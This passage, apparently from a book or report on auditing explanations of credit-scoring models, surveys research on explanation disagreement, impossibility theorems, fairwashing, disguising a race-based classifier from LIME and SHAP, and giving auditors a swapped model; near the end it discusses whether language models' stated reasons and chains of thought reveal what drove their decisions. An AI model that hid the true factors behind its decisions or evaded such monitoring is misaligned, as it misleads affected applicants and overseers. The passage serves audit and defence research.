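A lender could try several methods and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often run into disagreements. The data scientists worried about differences in which features ranked highest, in their order, and in whether a feature counted for or against the person. Twenty-four thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

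Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each feature to be in the same position, and sign agreement requires it to point in the same direction. Even the original scorecard can produce disagreement, as the refused applicant's case shows:

| Method | Income | Years in the job | Ranked first |
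|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 per thousand | +30 per year | Years in the job |
| SHAP, compared with the average applicant | −50 | −30 | Income |

With *k* = 2, feature agreement is 100%, but rank and sign agreement are both zero. Neither method is wrong, because one measures slopes and the other measures shortfalls.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted, from seven features, whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which have 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 10%. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels.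 LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The researchers suspected that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation. That may be part of the reason, but what each method measures also seems to matter. On the COMPAS data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by feature values or by their distance from a baseline.

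The same paper describes how people choose between conflicting explanations. Twenty-five participants, about half of them academics, each compared five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient-times-input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Of the 14 people who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to settle them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. An auditor who goes by intuition could easily discard a true explanation, such as one showing the earlier penalty for applying late at night.

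Agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that they describe the model correctly either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made such agreement part of a model's training objective, so a developer can adjust how much the methods agree. They may then agree because the model has become simpler, but an auditor would have to check that separately.

Some instability occurs whichever explanation method is used. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the earlier income and postcode models gave every existing applicant the same output, so training could plausibly have produced either. A faithful ranking puts income first for the income model and postcode first for the postcode model. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them,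 unless it leaves the two features unranked relative to each other. An auditor examining one refusal needs only the ranking for the model that made that decision. She shouldn't be reassured by a list of important features that stayed the same after every retraining.

### A benchmark with an answer key

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared a new explanation method with four established ones on invented tabular data, which gives some idea of how well common methods recover a known answer. Each dataset had 5,000 cases and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the correct outcome. The outcome depended on a weighted sum in the linear task, on curves and a product of two features in the sparse task, and mainly on products in the interaction task. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and repeated everything four times.

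The table gives the average rank correlation between each explanation and the answer key (1 is perfect), then the share of credit that went to irrelevant features.

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (new) | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
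| Gradient-times-input | 0.52; 30% | 0.40; 46% | 0.43; 54% |

Among the established methods, LIME ranked the features best on the linear task and worst on the other two. On the interaction task, LIME gave 63% of the credit to irrelevant features. Spreading the credit evenly over all 20 features would give them 70%, so LIME was only a little better than no explanation. SHAP did best among the established methods on both nonlinear tasks, but half of its credit on the interaction task was misplaced according to the key.

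The key describes the formula that generated the data, but the networks may have learned something else. On the nonlinear tasks, they fitted the training data perfectly, including errors that Katakam had added at random. To memorise those errors, a network has to use something in the inputs, quite possibly the irrelevant features. Some of the credit counted as misplaced may therefore reflect what the network used. Katakam makes this point about cases the network got wrong and excludes them, but it may also apply to the remaining cases, because the same network produced those answers.

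The key also depends on a particular definition of importance. For the nonlinear tasks, it multiplies each feature's value by the formula's slope. One formula includes the square of a feature whose average is 0 and whose square averages 1. When this feature equals 1, the slope is 2, so the key gives it 1 × 2 = 2 before scaling. SHAP instead subtracts the square's average from its value in this case and gets 1 − 1 = 0. SHAP therefore loses marks because it defines importance differently. The new method is a filtered form of the key's calculation, which may have helped it, although the unfiltered form did badly.

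The two real datasets had no known correct explanations to compare against, so Katakam used ROAR. The model's average accuracy after feature removal differed by less than two percentage points between methods, and Katakam concluded that none clearly dominated. But on one of the datasets, the model may have had little accuracy to lose. About 22% of the credit card customers in it defaulted, so predicting that nobody will default is right about 78% of the time, and Katakam's model started at 77.4%. Even a clear result would have been only an average across the dataset, like permutation importance.

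### What an attribution leaves open about nearby cases

Better software could fix some of these faults, but not the one that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues identified in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). They asked whether a reader can infer from an attribution how the model behaves near a case, for example whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score or whether a given feature affects the score at all.

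Suppose a model uses only income, and the population has equal numbers of people earning 40, 50 and 90. With one feature, the SHAP value is just the applicant's score minus the average score. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Score at 40 | Score at 50 | Score at 90 | Average | SHAP value at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 580 | 740 | 620 | −80 |
| B | 540 | 540 | 780 | 620 | −80 |
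| C | 540 | 500 | 820 | 620 | −80 |

An applicant who earns 40 gets the same score and the same explanation from models A, B and C. If her income rises to 50, her score rises by 40 points under A, stays the same under B and falls by 40 points under C. She cannot tell from the explanation which model scored her.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version for attributions that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the comparison group. Linear means that when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. For any test that relies on such an attribution to choose between two kinds of behaviour,

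specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test should detect models in which more income lowers the score. Its sensitivity is the share of these models that it catches, and its specificity is the share of other models that it correctly clears, both measured on the models that are hardest for the test. If its sensitivity is 70%, its specificity can be at most 30%, so it wrongly flags at least 70% of the hardest models it should clear. Flagging 70% of models at random, without using the explanation, would do equally well.

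The theorem has two main conditions. The comparison group must include people outside the neighbourhood, as it normally does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough for their outputs to vary freely outside that neighbourhood, as those of reasonably large neural networks can. Linear models are too restricted for the theorem to apply, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

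A worst case among all possible networks might never arise from real training, so the researchers also ran experiments. On each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases from each. They then moved individual features up and down by up to a tenth of their range to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The theory also favours plain gradients for small enough changes, because a gradient measures only the slope at the case being explained.

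The −80 correctly measures how far the applicant is below the average, but it is a mistake to read it as advice. A lender that turns "income: −80" into "a higher income would help" has added a claim that the attribution doesn't support. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model many times to answer it. For this applicant, that means entering incomes of 41, 42 and so on and reading off the scores. An auditor with access to the model can do this in minutes, but the applicant can't.

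### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues ask the broader question of whether a reader learns anything new about the model from a per-decision explanation of any kind. A faithful explanation can still fail this test. For example, "Your score was 540 because the model gave you 540" is accurate, but a reader who already knows the score learns nothing new about the model from it.

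Their definition compares two sets of functions. Start with everything the model could be, given what the reader already knows, for example "some decision tree". Keep the functions that give this applicant 540, and call them the *predict* set. Then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation, and call them the *explain* set. The explanation is informative if the explain set is less complex than the predict set:

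R(explain set) < R(predict set)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. To calculate it, draw *n* people at random and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Find the function in the set that best matches the coin tosses, and average the quality of the match over many draws:

R(F) = average of [ largest value, over all f in F, of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ÷ n ]

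Here σ₁ is the first coin toss and f(x₁) is the function's output for the first person. If a set of functions can match any pattern of tosses, it allows almost any treatment of those people. An explanation that leaves the set this flexible has ruled out nothing important, even if it has excluded some functions.

Gradients show how this can happen. Suppose the applicant learns her score, 540, and the slope for income, 2 points per thousand. Let *d* be the extra income in thousands. These three curves all fit what she knows:

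- 540 + 2d
- 540 + 2d + 0.1d²
- 540 + 2d − 0.1d²

With an extra 30 thousand, the three curves give scores of 600, 690 and 510, so she would get the loan under two of them but not the third. Many more curves pass through the same point with the same slope. The proof for differentiable functions, which have a slope everywhere, extends this idea. It starts with a function that matches the coin tosses as well as possible and bends it in a tiny stretch around the applicant until the slope there is 2. Everybody else keeps the same score, so the function still matches the coin tosses as well as before.

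SHAP uses more of the model's outputs. With 20 features, it condenses more than a million averages into 20 numbers. But these numbers depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A sufficiently deep decision tree can produce the same numbers and still treat everyone else in any way at all. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so that almost nobody shares an exact value with the applicant. In real credit data, many people have been in a job for exactly two years, so SHAP may constrain the model more than the theorem suggests.

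The results for the other methods depend on how much the explanation promises:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope has known limits on its size and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
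| Anchor without exceptions | | It covers some share of the population, even for trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that gives one case with another outcome | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual with a guarantee that nothing closer changes the outcome | | Always, for both of these families |

Counterfactual software usually searches nearby cases until it finds one that changes the decision, and it gives no such guarantee. Collecting more explanations doesn't help by itself, since Günther and colleagues say their negative results hold for any number of them. They conclude that current explanations are hard to consider appropriate for auditing or under the AI Act unless the developer adds information about the model or the range of cases for which the explanation holds.

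That conclusion seems too strong for counterfactuals. "With four years in the job you would have been approved" is uninformative by this definition because it describes a single point. It may still be all the applicant wants to know, and an auditor can confirm it with one run of the model. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only concern the decision at hand, and reply that the methods probe the model at other points, so an explanation should give some information about its behaviour there. That demand is fair if the auditor wants to know how the model treats people in general, but less so if the question is whether this applicant had a route to approval.

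### Which guarantees an auditor can use

The positive results require a limit on how fast the slope can change, and a tighter limit makes the explanation more informative. Suppose the lender can prove that the slope for income never changes by more than 0.02 for each extra thousand. The applicant's score at an income of 70 can then differ from the straight line's 600 by at most 0.02 × 30² ÷ 2 = 9 points. At 80, the line gives 620 and the error is at most 16, so she would certainly be approved. With a limit of 0.2, her score at 70 could be anything from 510 to 690. Günther and colleagues would call the explanation informative in both cases, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet measure how informative an explanation is.

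The same gap weakens the result for shallow trees. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each three tests deep, is equivalent to one tree at most 3,000 tests deep. Because that depth has a known limit, SHAP is formally informative about the ensemble, but the theorem doesn't show that it gives enough information to be useful. The guarantee is much more meaningful for a single tree of depth three. But such a tree has at most eight possible outcomes, so an auditor who can confirm its depth from the file might as well read the tree.

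SHAP is more reliable for additive models, such as the scorecard, which add up a separate function of each feature. For these models, interventional SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution relative to the average. Günther and colleagues found that even these exact values can be uninformative if the functions are complicated enough, because one explanation gives only one point on each function's curve. An auditor who knows that the model is additive can trace the income curve point by point from many applicants' SHAP values for income. She can also test a claim that a model is additive, because everyone with an income of 40 should then get the same SHAP value for income, provided the lender uses the same comparison group and output scale. Two different values would refute the claim, but the test can't prove it, however many values match.

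Developers also defend attributions by saying they help find bugs. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. People who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to answer the survey, and earlier research found that some practitioners like explanations they misunderstand. Günther and colleagues stress that their negative results apply to a developer with the best intentions.

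Even so, a developer can use an unreliable attribution as a hint. When LIME marked the word "Posting" as a sign of atheism, she could delete the word and see whether the program's answer changed. An auditor who can run the model can test attributions the same way. Without that access, she can't check the attribution, and a list with no improper features doesn't show that the model uses none.

A statement about a whole region gives the auditor more to test. Suppose the lender attests that the network refuses everyone with an income below 45 and less than three years in the job. The auditor draws 300 cases at random from that region and runs them through the network. One approval proves the statement false. If she finds no approvals, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cases in the region are exceptions, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05.

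Strictly, the auditor has confirmed only an anchor with possible exceptions, which Günther and colleagues class as uninformative for trees of any depth. Their measure uses the tree that fits best after the sample is drawn, so the tree's exceptions can depend on who was drawn. If the lender fixes the deployed model before the auditor draws her cases, the model's exceptions can't depend on the sample, and the 1% limit is a real finding about how the model treats people in that region. It still gives no assurance to an applicant who is one of the exceptions.

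## How a provider can steer explanations, and why outsiders struggle to check

So far the lender has acted in good faith, and any errors in its explanations have been accidental. But a lender that has refused someone may prefer some explanations to others, since some could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. It also controls both the model and the software that generates the explanations.

### Opposed interests

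*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want its explanations to be as helpful as possible. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank benefits from an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so. Much of the technical research on explanations assumes cooperation, while the legal debate is mostly about people in the applicant's position.

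An expert who advises the same client for years has a reason to explain herself truthfully, because she could lose the client's trust by giving a false explanation. Bordt and colleagues point out that this incentive may be missing when the exchange happens only once or the reader can't test the explanation, and both are usually true for a loan applicant. A regulator deals with the same bank for years, so the bank has more reason to be truthful with it, but only if false explanations sometimes come to light.

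The bank can steer an explanation without lying. Bordt and colleagues identify four things it can vary: the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals. To show the effect of the method, they explained a tree ensemble's prediction for one person in four ways. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of 12 features, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the most weight to the ninth.

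A provider can hide a feature's effect through its choice of reference data, the group with which SHAP compares an applicant. Suppose a lender's model deducts 50 points from anyone who applies after midnight, as 10% of applicants do. The average applicant then loses 5 points, so if the lender compares a night-time applicant with all applicants, SHAP attributes −45 points to the hour she applied. If the lender compares her only with other night-time applicants, SHAP attributes 0 points to the hour, and the penalty disappears from her explanation. SHAP calculates both numbers correctly, and the lender could defend the narrower group as a like-for-like comparison.

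A provider can also steer explanations through its choice of model. A lender can often train several models that are equally accurate but make different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. It could then deploy the one with the most convenient explanations without losing accuracy.

These choices multiply, so a lender that tried four methods, three settings for each, five reference groups and ten models would have 600 explanations of a single refusal. Many would be alike, but the lender needs only one that it likes. Bordt and colleagues think this gives the lender enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest, even if it never sets out to defeat a particular method.

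Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. This is convincing for a question like "How much did income count?", because the answer depends on a convention. But "Would she have got the loan if she had applied at noon?" has a definite answer, which anyone who can run the model can find. They conclude that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

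### Choosing among true counterfactuals

A lender can also mislead with statements that are all true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A lender tells Alice that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, waits two years and gets the loan. She never learns that the lender would also have approved her first application if she had identified as male.

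To define cherry-picking, Hinns and colleagues start from the provider's procedure, which consists of one or more models, one or more explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results. Together, the models and methods produce a set of candidate counterfactuals for each person. A counterfactual *e* is cherry-picked if another candidate ranks above it:

rank(e) > 1

The worked example is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Each row describes a change that would get her the loan. The distance is calculated with all features scaled from 0 to 1.

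| Change | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 28,000, male | 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Income 30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 4 |
| Income 26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Income 35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.47 | 3 |
| Income 30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |

An arbitrary rule breaks the ties between the three candidate explanations that change three features. If the lender ranks by fewest changes, it should give the applicant the explanation that changes gender. But it can look at the candidates first, see that the third one avoids gender, and then announce that it ranks by distance. This puts the third explanation first, and an auditor who checks the announced rule finds nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance".

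They tested how visible such selection would be, using a model trained on Adult, a public dataset drawn from the US census. For each person they generated ten candidate explanations, and the hypothetical provider secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the closest candidate, an auditor who reran the procedure could see that some of its choices weren't the closest. When it claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes, the first 100 cases showed eight discrepancies, but the first ten showed none, so an auditor who checked only those ten would have cleared the provider.

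Detecting selective explanations is harder if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the counterfactual software with many seeds, both with all features open to change and with the sensitive ones excluded. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the run that excluded sensitive features changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by the usual measure of quality. The software stops at the first change that works, and a search over fewer features can find one sooner. An auditor therefore can't expect selective explanations to look worse than honest ones.

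| What the auditor receives | What she can check | What can escape her |
|---|---|---|
| The stated models, methods and ranking rule, with code and seeds | Whether this procedure produces the reported counterfactual and ranks it first | Runs, methods and rankings that the provider tried and didn't mention |
| Part of this, such as code without seeds | Whether the counterfactual is within the range the procedure could produce | Selection that resembles ordinary variation between runs |
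| Only the counterfactuals | Whether they contradict a claim about the model | Nearly everything else |

In the last row, outsiders have a limited ability to detect false explanations. Suppose a lender says that its model is linear, like the scorecard. It tells a woman earning 40,000 that she would have been approved with 60,000, and a man earning 60,000 that he would have been approved with 40,000. In a linear model, more income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the lender's account must be false. Hinns and colleagues use a similar pattern to show that a limit on the model's complexity can expose a false report.

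A lender can honestly leave gender out of its counterfactuals if it says that they cover only changes the applicant can make. Whatever the lender's motives, an auditor who can run the model can change the recorded gender of each refused applicant and count how many decisions change.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means presenting explanations that make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed that a provider could do this with explanations of the whole model or of single decisions.

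For the whole model, the explanation is often a stand-in, a simple model that imitates the complicated one and that people can read. Developers judge a stand-in by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the real model. High fidelity still leaves room for a fairer-looking version. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans:

| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Women's rate as a share of men's |
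|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | 600 | 400 | 67% |
| Stand-in A | 600 | 500 | 83% |
| Stand-in B | 550 | 450 | 82% |

Stand-in A approves 100 women whom the real model refuses. Stand-in B approves 50 such women and refuses 50 men whom the real model approves. Each stand-in matches the real model's decision in 95% of cases. A US rule of thumb for hiring treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Both stand-ins would pass this test, but the real model would fail it.

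Hinns and colleagues describe a detection method, published by Shamsabadi and colleagues in 2022, that compares fidelity between groups. It would raise suspicions about stand-in A, which matches the real model for all of the men but only 90% of the women. But stand-in B matches the model for 95% of each group, so the auditor also has to check the direction of the mismatches, all of which narrow the gap between men and women. Some mismatches are inevitable in any stand-in, and Hinns and colleagues report that no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

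Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a fairwashed stand-in could also rationalise later decisions about people whose cases were not used to build it, and that the manipulation could carry over to other models. They expect detection to be difficult in practice, and propose measuring how much unfairness varies among stand-ins with high fidelity. In the loan example, stand-ins with 95% fidelity could in principle have ratios anywhere from 50% to 83%, so a stand-in's ratio is weak evidence of the model's. An auditor who has the real decisions can calculate the model's 67% directly.

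### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can discriminate against real people while standard explanation software reports harmless reasons. They began with classifiers that based their decisions on a single sensitive feature. For COMPAS data, the classifier labelled every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. They then built disguised versions of these classifiers and used the software to explain the disguised versions' decisions on cases held back from training.

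With LIME, an irrelevant feature came out on top for every one of the COMPAS cases. With SHAP, race lost the top place in 84% of them. The results were similar for data on crime in US communities and on German borrowers:

| Data and deciding feature | LIME: deciding feature not on top | SHAP: deciding feature not on top | SHAP version: same decision as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
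| US communities, share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit, gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions aimed at LIME made the same decision as the original classifier in every case, while those aimed at SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions. Even so, a classifier that agrees with a race-only rule 91% of the time is racist, and SHAP mostly failed to show it.

These experiments show what is possible, not whether any lender has done it. An auditor could catch this particular classifier without any explanations, simply by counting its decisions by race. A model that gave race a small role alongside income and debt would be harder to catch by counting, because groups can also differ on those other features.

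Slack and colleagues varied two settings, LIME's kernel width and SHAP's reference data, and the disguises worked as well as before or better. But models disguised against LIME didn't fool SHAP, and models disguised against SHAP fooled LIME only some of the time. An auditor might therefore gain something by choosing the method after the provider has fixed its model, although a provider could prepare for more than one method.

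In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS results and then combined the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combination identified the bias under a wider range of disguises than either method alone, but it got worse as the disguises became more effective. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they never ran the most important test, which is against a disguise designed to defeat the combination. Multiplication also loses the direction of an effect. Because two negative numbers give a positive one, a feature that hurt the applicant according to both methods would appear to have helped her.

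In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) consider fairwashing a risk inherent in all post-hoc explanations. They argue that such methods can't certify that a model applies the same criteria to different groups. The defences published so far give auditors little reason to disagree.

### What outsiders can learn from decisions and explanations

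Rejected applicants could pool their letters, perhaps with the help of a campaign group, and check whether the lender's explanations fit its decisions, but it is hard to find enough people to whom the same explanation applies.

An auditor who could run the model needed 300 made-up cases to test the earlier claim that the lender refuses everyone with an income below 45 and less than three years in the job. An auditor who has only letters needs 300 real applicants who fit that description. She would have to collect about 6,000 letters if 5% of applicants fit it, and about 300 million if one in a million did.

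Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out the extent of this problem. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that approximates the model inside that region. The auditor receives only a random sample of cases with the model's decisions and explanations. She wants to estimate how many people received a bad explanation, meaning one whose rule differs from the model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region.

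The crucial quantity is λ, the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations covers. The data she needs grow roughly as 1 ÷ λ. More exactly, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if

number of cases ≤ 1 ÷ (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε))

where ε is the error that she is willing to tolerate. She might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions. The proof blocks this with models that have different shares of bad explanations but produce indistinguishable data until many of her cases fall in the same region.

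λ can be tiny when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with *d* features in which the cases lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model's answer alternates from each sphere to the next. Any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. Putting that share into the formula, with a tolerance of 0.001, gives an idea of the scale:

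| Features | Share covered by one explanation | Number of cases that is still too few |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | About 380,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | About 20 billion |

With 30 features, the auditor would need more cases than there are people alive. These numbers are only an illustration, because they combine results about two different kinds of explanation and the formula describes the worst case, which a real credit model may not resemble. But they use the more cautious of two versions of the constant in the proof, and the other would make them a thousand times larger.

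Larger regions make the job feasible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that always succeeds with enough data. The auditor sets aside some of the cases and checks their explanations against the decisions in all the others. Leaving out some slowly growing factors, she needs about

1 ÷ ε₂² + 1 ÷ (λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases. Here γ is the error rate above which an explanation counts as bad, ε₁ is her tolerance around that rate, and ε₂ is her tolerance for the final estimate. This also grows as 1 ÷ λ, so the two results nearly match.

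Suppose every explanation covers at least 5% of applicants, and the auditor wants to tell rules that are wrong for over 15% of the applicants they cover from rules that are wrong for under 5%. She will accept an error of ten percentage points in her final estimate. Under the full formula, about 760,000 cases are enough to guarantee success with 95% confidence. Much of that number is a safety margin, and far fewer might be enough in practice. A national regulator could perhaps collect 760,000 cases, but a group of rejected applicants could not.

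Outsiders can therefore most realistically check broad rules about a few features. Anchors works well for this on small tables of data, because it searches for rules that cover as many people as possible. SHAP doesn't fit the framework because it specifies neither a region nor a rule to apply there, so it gives outsiders less to check.

Explanations that match the decisions may still mislead. The rule about incomes below 45 could be accurate while the lender also refuses everyone from certain postcodes without saying so. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a match between explanations and decisions as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

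They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model. This follows from their results for complicated models. But outsiders can still prove a particular explanation false. If it gives a rule without exceptions, one approval letter to an applicant who should have been rejected under that rule refutes it.

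### Whether the auditor has the real model

An auditor who can run the model can create as many cases in a region as she likes, even if few real people fall inside it. But the provider may have given her a different model from the one it uses on the public.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) study this kind of deception, which they also call fairwashing, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. In their scenario, a company gives auditors a special interface for submitting test cases and could connect it to a fair model while an unfair one makes the real decisions. An auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect the switch if the answers are consistent and meet the fairness standard. Something similar may already have happened, whether by accident or on purpose. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies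 between the data from TikTok's official interface and what the public saw.

An auditor can check the company's answers against a second source that the company doesn't control. For a lender, this could be the decision letters that real applicants received. The auditor submits the same applicants' details through the official interface and counts how often the answers differ from the letters.

Her second source may be incomplete. It might give applicants' names but not their gender, so she has to guess gender from the name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated an audit in which such guesses were right 94.2% of the time. When the auditor used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks, she detected the deception 70% of the time. Wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks. They would produce 13 or more less than 5% of the time, so that many would be good grounds for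 suspicion.

She must get the 94.2% figure from a source other than the company. If the company persuaded her that the guesses were wrong 20% of the time, she would expect about 25 mismatches and could mistake evidence of a switch for ordinary error.

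## When a language model explains its own decision

A credit scorecard takes a fixed list of features, and so does a neural network that might replace it. A language model can instead read an applicant's whole file, recommend a refusal and then write the reasons for it. Suppose the lender switches to a language model and gives it the application form, a letter from the applicant's employer and a year of bank statements.

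The features are now tokens, the words and parts of words into which the software splits a text. Exact SHAP is already impractical beyond about 20 features, and with 5,000 tokens it would have to work through 2^5000 feature sets, a number with about 1,500 digits. In *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) conclude that exact SHAP is infeasible for language models. They also object that LIME's rankings vary significantly between runs on the same input.

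Analysts don't need exact values for single tokens. They can estimate values from a sample of token sets, as KernelSHAP does, or treat each paragraph or fact as one feature. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applied SHAP to language models that classified financial tables, which have far fewer columns than a loan file has tokens. Grouping tokens also makes the result easier to understand, since a score for the word "not" on page 7 would mean little to an applicant. But as with reason codes, the ranking of features can depend on how they are grouped.

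A lender can get a written reason with much less work by adding "explain your decision" to the model's instructions. The model then produces a fluent paragraph. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit explanations written by language models, warns that fluency can make an ungrounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

### Reasons, reasoning and logs

To explain a loan refusal, a lender could give an auditor a reason the model wrote afterwards, the reasoning it wrote beforehand, or a log of what it did.

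If the model writes its reason after the refusal, the reason can't have contributed to the refusal. The model generates it separately, from the file, its own answer and the request to explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether such reasons come from introspection. It also notes that a model's answers and reasons can both vary between identical runs, and that asking for an explanation can make the model's predictions worse. So if a lender reruns an old case with "explain your decision" added, the explanation is for the new run, which may differ from the one that refused the applicant.

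The reasons a language model gives after a decision still carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues had other models predict a language model's behaviour, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points but, even for the best models, corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

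The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It can influence the answer, because the model produces each new token from everything already written. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a study of eleven models, finds that this text stays informative when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. If the lender's model has to add up twelve months of debt payments, the sum will probably appear in the text. Marking an applicant down for her first name takes no written steps, so the text may contain no trace of it. In some outputs in the study, the answer came before the "reasoning", and an auditor can spot this from the order of the raw text. OpenAI reported lower chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

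An agent's log is evidence of what the agent did. The lender's log might show that the agent opened the application, searched the web for the applicant's name, requested her credit file and recorded a refusal. The web search may break the lender's rules even if it didn't affect the decision. The log doesn't show why the agent refused her, or whether the search results made any difference. A complete log can show that the agent never received a document and so couldn't have read it. The agent could still have guessed at the contents, for example by inferring her ethnicity from her name.

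### Planted cues

To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers can ask it a question, then ask again with a cue that points to a particular answer. They select the cases in which the model switches to that answer and count how many of its explanations mention the cue.

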